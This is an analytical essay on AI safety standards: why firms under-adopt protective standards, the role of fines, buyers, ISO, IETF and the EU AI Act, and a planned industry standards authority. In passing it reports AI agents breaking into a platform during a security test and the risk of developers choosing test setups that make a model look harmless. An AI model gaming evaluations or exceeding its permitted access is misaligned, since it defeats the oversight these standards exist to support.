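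Roberts and Ziosi acknowledge most of their study's limits. They do not claim that one case represents all of AI governance. People who write standards have an interest in their own institution writing more, and one interviewee joked that some of them think ISO should have a standard for everything. Nobody publishes data on which firms have adopted which standards, so the findings on adoption are insiders' impressions. ISO also helped pay for the research, which makes the criticisms of ISO more credible and the conclusion that ISO should keep a role slightly less credible. The findings on fairness may also not apply to other risks. Most people agree that a chatbot should not help someone build a biological weapon, so disputes about values are probably milder for that risk, but the tests are newer.

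### Why AI firms can do without common safety rules

Internet firms needed common protocols to connect, but an AI company can sell its model even if it tests for bias or dangerous behaviour differently from its rivals. AI safety standards therefore lack the main incentive that led firms to adopt the IETF's standards. At a panel in February 2026, Etienne Chaponniere of the chip maker Qualcomm, which deals with both telecoms and AI safety standards, said that a telecoms company cannot ship a product that doesn't comply with the standard, while AI safety standards tend to arrive after the products (transcript in Digital Watch, *Setting the Rules*, 2026).

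In an invented example, adopting a common protocol costs each of two firms $2 million, and connecting their networks is worth $5 million to each. If both adopt, each gains $3 million. A firm that adopts alone loses $2 million, so each wants some assurance that the other will join. But once both have joined, a firm that left would give up its $3 million gain, so no regulator has to keep it in.

Now suppose the standard requires a safety test that costs each firm 4. Each test prevents accidents, which is worth 4 to the public and 3 to each of the two firms, because an accident at one AI company makes customers wary of both. If both firms test, each gets 6 from the two tests and pays 4, so it comes out 2 ahead. If only one tests, it loses 1 and its rival gains 3. If neither tests, both get 0. Each firm therefore does better by 1 if it skips the test, whatever the other does. Both skip and end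 up with 0 instead of 2, and the public misses out on 8. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Cihon described.

| Illustrative payoffs | Both adopt | Only one adopts | Neither adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common protocol | 3 each | Adopter −2, other 0 | 0 each |
| Safety test, no outside pressure | 2 each | Adopter −1, other 3 | 0 each |
| Safety test, expected fine of 2.5 for skipping | 2 each | Adopter −1, other 0.5 | −2.5 each |
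| Safety test, contract worth 2 for testing | 4 each | Adopter 1, other 3 | 0 each |

AI companies describe their own position in similar terms. On the panel that Digital Watch transcribed, Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind said that protecting against the more extreme risks can be quite costly, and that a safety incident would be the worst thing for adoption. She concluded that the industry has a strong reason to agree on standards. That is also true in the example, since both firms prefer 2 to 0, but each would still rather the other paid for the protection.

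### What a fine or a customer can change

Suppose the law fines a firm 5 for skipping the test, and the regulator catches half the firms that skip it. The expected fine is 2.5. Both firms test, because any expected fine above 1 outweighs what a firm gains by skipping. If the regulator catches only one offender in ten, the expected fine falls to 0.5 and both firms go back to skipping.

Legal pressure has already changed some companies' priorities. The Center for Data Innovation counts three US states and the EU as having statutes on the most capable general-purpose models. Barnhart said that Google DeepMind had not invested heavily in standards before, but now gives them the highest priority because regulations refer to standards that nobody has written yet. However, Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works with leading AI developers, pointed out in the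 same Digital Watch transcript that some US states require developers to have a safety framework without specifying what goes in it. Fines for lacking a framework therefore do little to deter companies from writing weak ones.

Customers can have the same effect as a fine by rewarding firms that test. If each firm that runs the test wins a contract worth 2, each does better by testing, whatever the other firm does. *Position* (2026) recommends that governments and other large buyers reward adherence to standards in this way. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) applies a similar idea to insurers, who could charge more when a company cannot show that it meets a standard, and to investors, who could pay less.

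Roberts and Ziosi are less hopeful about pressure from customers. In some industries, a few buyers make up so much of the market that suppliers must meet their demands. General-purpose AI models sell to banks, hospitals, schools and software firms, so buying power is divided among many customers. In the example, a buyer offering a contract worth 0.5 would change nothing alone, though several buyers asking for the same certificate might. Developers also keep changing their models, so a certificate may soon be out of date. Some interviewees thought it might be better to certify the organisation, but a hospital could not learn from that certificate how the model performs.

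Trade law, which Cihon hoped would spread standards, may not help much either. WTO rules let a country depart from an international standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for its policy goals. Roberts and Ziosi also note that national rules diverge in practice.

Their interviewees reported low adoption of international AI standards, with some exceptions. They blamed weak incentives and the number of competing documents. Business consortia and government institutes publish guidance that often serves the same purpose as a formal standard, and many people felt overwhelmed by the choice.

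### Disagreements about values

Standards committees expect people to put their objections in technical terms. This works well for the size of a plug, but less well for fairness. One of Roberts and Ziosi's examples is the four-fifths rule, a US test for discrimination in hiring. Under this rule, an employer may be discriminating if a protected group's selection rate is less than 80 per cent of the most favoured group's. Suppose an AI system shortlists 50 of every 100 men who apply. Shortlisting 40 of every 100 women would be acceptable, while shortlisting 35 would be a warning sign.

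One interviewee said that UK equality laws would make it illegal to deploy a standard based on this rule there, but Roberts and Ziosi cite no statute or case to support this. The objection would hold even if the interviewee were wrong about UK law. If one country's courts accept a fixed ratio and another's look at whether the employer could justify the difference, a company could pass the international test and still lose a discrimination case. The rule is also hard to apply to a chatbot, which produces text and may not select anyone. An answer that stereotypes disabled people can do harm without affecting any selection rate.

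A committee can avoid part of this problem by standardising the measurement and leaving the pass mark to others. An ISO/IEC report from 2021 treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not deal directly with fairness. Rebecca Weiss, who runs the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, described a similar approach in the Digital Watch transcript. A benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, can estimate how likely a system is to behave badly under stated conditions, and each industry can decide whether that likelihood is acceptable. Comparable results would be useful, but the test protects nobody until a regulator or customer sets a pass mark, and they would have to settle the same argument about values.

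### Who can afford to take part

One interviewee told Roberts and Ziosi that large technology companies pay experts to work 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society representatives struggle to find five. The 80 hours may be an exaggeration, but other interviewees also said that civil society groups, small companies and poorer countries lacked the time and money to take part fully. One estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable with the process. Delegates from poorer countries often abstained from votes. The rule of one vote per country does not prevent corporate influence, because a multinational company can put its employees on several national committees.

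Company-paid experts probably do less harm at the IETF than at AI standards bodies, because engineers can ignore a bad protocol but job applicants can't reject a weak bias test. Mueller and Yoo expect large companies with different interests to check one another, but most AI developers presumably share an interest in cheap safety tests.

Small companies may suffer less from being absent from standards committees. Chaponniere argued that a start-up with no time to take part can still follow a finished standard instead of inventing its own system for managing risk. This helps as long as following the standard does not require the staff and budget of the companies that wrote it.

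Interviewees also said that OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent from standards bodies. These companies had no tradition of taking part, and their products did not depend on the resulting standards. This has started to change. By February 2026, OpenAI had an AI standards lead, who spoke on the panel that Digital Watch transcribed.

NIST and the AI Standards Hub have tried to widen participation by collecting outside comments on drafts and passing them to the committees. Some civil society interviewees doubted that commenting would give them much influence. Full participation has also caused problems, because people who could attend only some meetings reopened questions that the others had nearly settled.

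### Tests that go out of date

An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, and AI systems can change a great deal in that time. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark that puts an AI system into unfamiliar puzzle games without telling it the rules or the goal. In March 2026 humans could solve all of the games, while the leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7 per cent on the benchmark's standard setup. By November a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 70.3 per cent on that setup, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). A committee that started in March 2026 on the shortest ISO schedule would publish in September 2027.

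ARC-AGI-3 measures reasoning and planning, not safety, but safety standards often depend on judgements about what AI systems can do. A committee that used the March scores to decide which safeguards to require would have been badly out of date within eight months.

The same results show that a useful test must specify its setup in detail. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with extra software that let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8 per cent on the standard setup and 97.5 per cent with such software. If a safety standard required a test for some dangerous ability but did not specify the setup, a company could choose a setup that made its model look harmless.

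Publishing a test can also spoil it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, believes that developers trained their models, intentionally or not, on large amounts of material resembling its two earlier tests. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the tests. The foundation therefore keeps its official test tasks private. The IETF can publish everything because a protocol works just as well when everyone has read it. A body writing safety tests would probably have to publish its method but keep some questions secret, which would make its work harder for outsiders to check.

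Whether standards are slow depends on the comparison. *AI & Global Governance* (Cihon, 2019), an early article in favour of AI standards, counts their speed as an advantage because a standard normally takes no more than four years, while the OECD's privacy principles took nearly 40 to gain real force. ISO also has faster procedures, including one that lets an outside organisation submit its own specification for approval. Roberts and Ziosi think these are still too slow for AI, and that their lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to get their own way. Updates add further delay after publication, since committees typically revise standards every five years, though they can start sooner (*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, 2024).

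### Dividing the work

Roberts and Ziosi do not conclude that standards bodies are useless for AI. They reject letting newer organisations replace ISO and IEC, as the IETF did for the internet, because safety standards need outside pressure. ISO and IEC already have ties to governments and established certification schemes, which a new consortium would lack. They also reject speeding up ISO generally, because this would weaken its consensus procedures and still leave it slower than the newer groups.

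One proposal is for standards bodies to handle general, well-understood ("trailing-edge") matters and leave "leading-edge" tests to business consortia and AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced AI. A standard for a shipping container can give its dimensions and required strength, and a manufacturer needs little else. A standard for an AI developer might require it to look for dangerous abilities, test for them and add safeguards, but the details would go in a separate *technical specification*, a detailed requirement or test that makes the general standard measurable. The specification would set out the tasks, the software the model may use and the scoring method. The institute or consortium could replace it when models improved, without reopening the standard.

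Safety institutes have some advantages for this work. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* points to their technical staff, their standing as public bodies and their contacts abroad. It rates a small group of like-minded governments above a body as inclusive as SC 42 on expertise and speed, but below it on legitimacy. When Roberts and Ziosi wrote, MLCommons had a formal link to SC 42, but ties between the standards bodies and the safety institutes appeared weak.

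SC 42 has not limited itself to general standards. According to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026), it is drafting ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers benchmarking LLMs and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The standard could still fit the proposal if it covers how to design and report a test and leaves the choice of tasks to others. If it prescribes particular tests, it will need frequent revision.

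The proposal deals well with speed but does not solve the incentive problem, since a company can ignore an excellent test as easily as a vague standard. It may also make unequal participation worse, because the choice of tasks and scoring largely determines how strict a test is, and those choices could fall to consortia in which AI companies have more influence than they do in SC 42.

### Enforceable rules and durable processes

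Gupta (2024) goes further in *Industry AI “Standards” May Be a Good Band-Aid*, arguing that AI standards need the force of law. He points to model cards, in which developers describe their models. Meta disclosed the data behind its first LLaMA model but not the data behind Llama 2. He also cites a March 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which found that ChatGPT Plus and Midjourney would produce fake election images despite policies against election misinformation. Midjourney, which did worst in the tests, blocked fake images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump a few days later.

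These cases involve companies' own policies, not standards from an outside body, so they are only indirect evidence about ISO or IEEE. They show how easily a company can depart from a voluntary practice when no one checks. The Midjourney case suggests that bad publicity can work too, but only after someone has run the tests and published the results.

Gupta still wants standards bodies to write the requirements, with governments enforcing them. Roberts and Ziosi also see a need for outside pressure, so he disagrees with them less than his conclusion might suggest. But governments need definite requirements to enforce, and Gupta himself cites a finding by Hadrien Pouget and Ranj Zuhdi that AI standards contain fewer concrete requirements than standards in other fields. Barnhart thinks the law will help correct this, because regulators are unlikely to accept a very abstract standard as evidence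 of compliance.

Meserole would address the problem of speed by standardising the process first. A company can identify a risk, measure it and put controls in place whatever kind of model it has built, so a standard for those steps can last while the tests change. In the Digital Watch transcript he gives ISO/IEC 42001 as an example of a standard that has stayed useful as the technology changed. This is a good reply to the claim that every AI standard will be obsolete on publication. But a process standard lasts partly because it leaves out the details that go out of date, and the protection it gives depends on those details. One company might try a thousand ways of misusing its model before release and another might try ten, and an auditor could certify both.

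## Evidence on whether AI standards are adopted, and by whom

If the incentive argument is right, firms will neglect standards whose benefits go mostly to other people. The IETF's record is one way to test this, because some of its security standards cost network operators money to implement but protect strangers.

### Two security standards on the internet

Every packet of data carries its sender's address, but routers can deliver the packet without checking that the address is genuine. An attacker can therefore send a public server a request that carries a victim's address, and the server will send its reply to the victim. If a 60-byte request draws a 3,000-byte reply, the attacker has multiplied the traffic fiftyfold and hidden where it came from.

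In May 2000 the IETF published BCP 38, a remedy for packets with forged source addresses. An internet provider knows which addresses its customers hold, so it should drop any packet that leaves a customer's connection with a different source address. This filtering mostly benefits people on other networks, but the provider has to configure its routers, keep the filters current and fix the problem when a filter blocks a customer who legitimately uses two providers.

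Luckie, Beverly and colleagues (2019) measured uptake in *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* by having volunteers' computers try to send packets with false addresses. In the year to August 2019, at least a quarter of the networks they tested let such packets out. Volunteers are not a random sample, so the true share may differ. The researchers also tried to get the gaps closed and succeeded for 352 blocks of addresses, but roughly ten times as many stayed open.

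As many as three-quarters of the tested networks filtered, more than a simple prisoner's dilemma would predict, but an attacker needs to find only one network that doesn't.

Signed routing records address a different weakness, which is that networks traditionally accepted their neighbours' claims about which addresses they could reach without checking them. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom, which was trying to block YouTube in Pakistan, announced a route to some of YouTube's addresses. The announcement spread abroad and cut off much of the world from the site for about two hours. Under a system that the IETF standardised from 2012, the holder of a block of addresses signs a record naming the network entitled to announce it. Other networks can then reject announcements that conflict with the record.

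Signing takes fairly little work and protects the signer's own traffic. Checking takes more work, and the network that checks shares the benefit with the signer. According to NIST's public monitor, signed records covered more than half of the routes in the main (IPv4) routing system in May 2024. That figure does not measure how many networks check the records, but some large ones do, including AT&T, which began rejecting conflicting routes from its peers in 2019.

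One of these figures counts networks and the other counts routes, so they can't be used to compare how far the two standards have spread. It is more useful to compare what each achieves when only partly adopted. A signed record helps its owner wherever other networks check it, even if most address holders never sign, but address filtering does little to stop attacks until nearly every network does it.

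AI risks seem to divide in a similar way. A bias test on one recruiter's software helps the people who apply through that recruiter, whatever its competitors do. Safeguards against helping someone build a biological weapon are closer to BCP 38. A would-be attacker can switch to any capable model that lacks them, so a standard for these safeguards could fail even if nine out of ten leading developers followed it.

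### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Roberts and Ziosi list Anthropic and Infosys among the users of ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI. There is no public data on adopters, so the evidence is mostly companies' own announcements. These overrepresent successful adopters, because a company that fails an audit or decides against one has little reason to publicise it.

A certificate means an independent auditor has examined a company's management system within a stated scope. The company proposes the scope, so a certificate can cover a commercial service and leave out experimental models. Even within that scope, a certificate is reasonable evidence that the company has a process for managing risk, but weak evidence that any particular model is safe.

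Companies have also written their own safety policies for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such policies, and that four more joined later. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made its count, twelve companies had published one. These policies are easier to adopt than a common standard because each company chooses its own requirements. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares five of them with international risk-management standards, which it describes as products of consensus and decades of practice.

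A company can also publish a policy without carrying it out well. According to Mexico Business News' *Major AI Labs Fall Short of Emerging Global Safety Standards*, an outside assessment found that four leading companies lacked mature processes for oversight, stress testing and containment of the far more capable systems they hope to build.

A public register of certificates would help settle how far firms adopt protective standards without being pushed. It would need to give the scope of each certificate and record whether a customer or regulator had asked for it. Independent testers could then run the same safety tests on certified and uncertified firms' models, before and after the certified firms received their certificates. If many firms sought certificates unprompted and their models improved more than those of uncertified firms, that would be strong evidence against the incentive argument.

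### Europe's attempt to give standards legal force

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. The Act describes these duties in general terms, and the detail is supposed to come from *harmonised standards*, European standards that the European Commission requests. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a firm that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. A firm may comply in some other way, but it must then show that it does.

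The Commission sent its request to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force. The request covered ten subjects and set a deadline of April 2025, which the bodies missed. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures under which a small group of experts would finish the most delayed drafts, and a draft that passed its first ballot could be published without the usual second one. That month they also released a draft on quality management for comment. Their new target was the last quarter of 2026, but the first high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026.

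Roberts and Ziosi note that many European standards derive from ISO/IEC work, but Europe could not adopt the international standards unchanged. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, whereas the Act is meant to protect other people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so the European committee wrote a separate quality-management standard. Legal backing increased the pressure to follow the European standards, but it also made them harder to draft because the text had to meet stricter demands.

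In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties until six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with final dates in case that took too long. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the resulting amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The amendment moved the duties to those final dates: 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

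The late standards explain much of the delay. The Commission gave them as its main reason, and its original plan tied the start of the duties to them. But several governments were also slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the Act, and the Commission was behind with its own guidance on which systems count as high-risk. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies had asked for a two-year pause. The Act also let the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies failed to deliver, so postponement was a choice. The missing standards probably made some delay very hard to avoid, while politics did more to determine its length. If the standards are ready well before December 2027 and governments still postpone the duties again, that would suggest the standards were never the main obstacle.

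The Act's duties for general-purpose models, which began in August 2025, are supported by a code of practice rather than a standard. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted the code in under a year, after consulting companies and civil society. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Legal backing got most of the leading developers to sign a common text fairly quickly, but a standards body didn't write it and the participants didn't have to reach consensus.

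### Where frontier companies already work together

Roberts and Ziosi found little demand for interoperability standards in AI at a time when most people used a model by typing into it. AI agents now visit websites and operate other companies' software, so they have to connect to outside systems. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way for models to reach outside tools and data. OpenAI adopted its rival's protocol within about four months, since a tool built once for the protocol would then work with both companies' models. Much the same incentive spread TCP/IP. In December 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and the payments company Block set up the Agentic AI Foundation to develop open standards for agents, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business were among its first members.

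*W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two related problems that the IETF has taken up. One is how automated visitors can prove their identity to websites, which its Web Bot Auth group is working on. A company's crawler, the program that collects web pages, signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature with the matching public key. Both sides gain, because the site can turn away impostors and the genuine crawler is more likely to get in.

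The other group, AI Preferences, is designing a way for publishers to state whether AI companies may train on their pages. A publisher could attach the preference to a page or put it in robots.txt, the file that gives crawlers instructions. The group leaves enforcement to others and does not try to check whether an AI company has respected the preference. A company that honours it loses training data while the publisher benefits, so this is an externality standard even though the IETF is writing it. The group began in early 2025 and planned to finish that August, but Flanagan describes it as still at work in October 2026. Websites that can identify crawlers could eventually block those that ignore their preferences, which would put some pressure on AI companies to comply.

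Engineers from Google and Microsoft have been developing WebMCP in a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). WebMCP would let a web page offer its functions directly to an agent. A travel site could expose a "search flights" function, for example, so the agent would not have to work out which buttons to press. Anyone can join a W3C community group, but its reports are not W3C standards.

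Frontier companies have joined some open work on safety too. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists SC 42 and the IETF among the bodies in which the company takes part. OpenAI also helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn general standards into criteria that an assessor can check, according to its host, the Linux Foundation (2026). Google and Microsoft are also initial members, but Anthropic and Meta are not. Nemko Digital, another member, says that members write the specifications in working groups that any member can join, and that the results will be public.

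Appia also plans to let companies reuse their suppliers' evidence. Suppose a company builds a diagnostic assistant on another company's model. If the model's developer has already shown that it meets the relevant criteria, the assistant's maker can reuse that evidence and test only what it has added. This would give a protective standard some of the appeal of a connecting one, because other companies would find it easier to build on a model whose developer met the standard. It is too early to know how strict the criteria will be or how many companies will meet them.

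### The companies' own standards authority

Three frontier companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, want a separate body for their most serious safety questions. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that the three were working on the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea grew out of a July proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, since such testing needs expensive computers and highly paid specialists.

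By 24 September the project had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and a target of launching by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were now proceeding without government oversight. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese-language account of that report, said the body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, accredit auditors and spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. The working group had not decided whether the body should run tests itself or leave them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government office that already runs some.

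The planned AI standards body is modelled on FINRA, which regulates American brokers. FINRA is private, but US law requires most brokerage firms to belong to it, a government agency oversees its rules, and it can fine or expel members. Nobody had set out the AI body's enforcement powers, however, according to *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader ...* (Steele, 2026) argues from the record of finance that self-regulatory bodies can do a limited job but are no substitute for public oversight.

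李 reports that the membership rules were also undecided, and that Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, were not expected to face evaluation in the first round. They could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. The authority would set that threshold, so its founders might decide which competitors had to pass their tests. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails and says the dispute is over who writes them.

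| | Subject | Who can take part | Frontier companies involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF groups on AI | Publishers' preferences, identity of crawlers | Anyone | OpenAI takes part in IETF work |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Connecting agents to tools and software | Members govern; outsiders can contribute to projects | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft |
| Appia Foundation | Criteria for assessing AI systems | Members | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft |
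| Planned standards authority | Tests before release, incident reports, auditors | Undecided in September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |

The companies may have good reasons for some secrecy. A test of whether a model helps with biological weapons can contain dangerous information, and developers can train their models to pass a published test. Neither is a reason for the authority to keep its membership rules, minutes or methods private. If it publishes those and lets a company like Cohere object and get a reasoned answer, it will resemble the IETF more than its critics expect. Otherwise, the three companies' presence in SC 42 or Appia will be weak evidence that they accept open standard-setting where it might slow them down.

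### Whether the timing fits the threat of law

The companies developed their plan while also asking for legislation. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules, and eight days later Anthropic published a proposal for government testing modelled on aviation. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's blueprint specified preemption, the power of federal law to override state laws, far more fully than the measurement methods that the rest of the blueprint depended on. The companies may therefore want federal rules partly to replace existing state laws on frontier AI.

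ARI (2026), an advocacy group for AI regulation, also reported in August that the Trump administration was regularly blocking the release of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. So the companies faced government pressure that summer even without a federal statute.

That part of the sequence fits the view that firms write voluntary standards to head off stricter rules, but what happened next fits less well. A draft executive order would have created a body with federal oversight, but it stalled within the administration. 李 attributes this to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. If the threat of federal action were the only motive, the three companies should have lost interest then. They carried on, though they were still under some pressure, because the White House had told them to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything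 more. Meta and Nvidia faced the same prospect of regulation but resisted the proposed body.

Other pressures were growing. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test, and in September researchers who had left leading AI companies warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. Either event might have prompted the companies to act without a bill in Congress.

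On 30 September Meta and Nvidia, which had resisted a new regulator, joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in signing a White House commitment to internal controls and independent audits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the commitment had no means of enforcement and that President Trump still opposed federal legislation. On 1 December Faridi (2026) reported further public calls from Anthropic and OpenAI for limits on the most advanced systems in *Anthropic, OpenAI Recommend Structured Constraints On Frontier AI Models*.

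By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer describes in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model, but would not set binding safety standards for developers to meet.
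- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause.

None of the three is law. The companies' talks began months before this account of the bills, so the timing doesn't show that these particular proposals prompted the talks, though the general prospect of legislation might have. Better evidence would come from the companies' internal records, or from what they do if Congress drops the bills. If they then keep paying for the authority and accept a test that delays one of their own releases, something other than fear of legislation must be motivating them.
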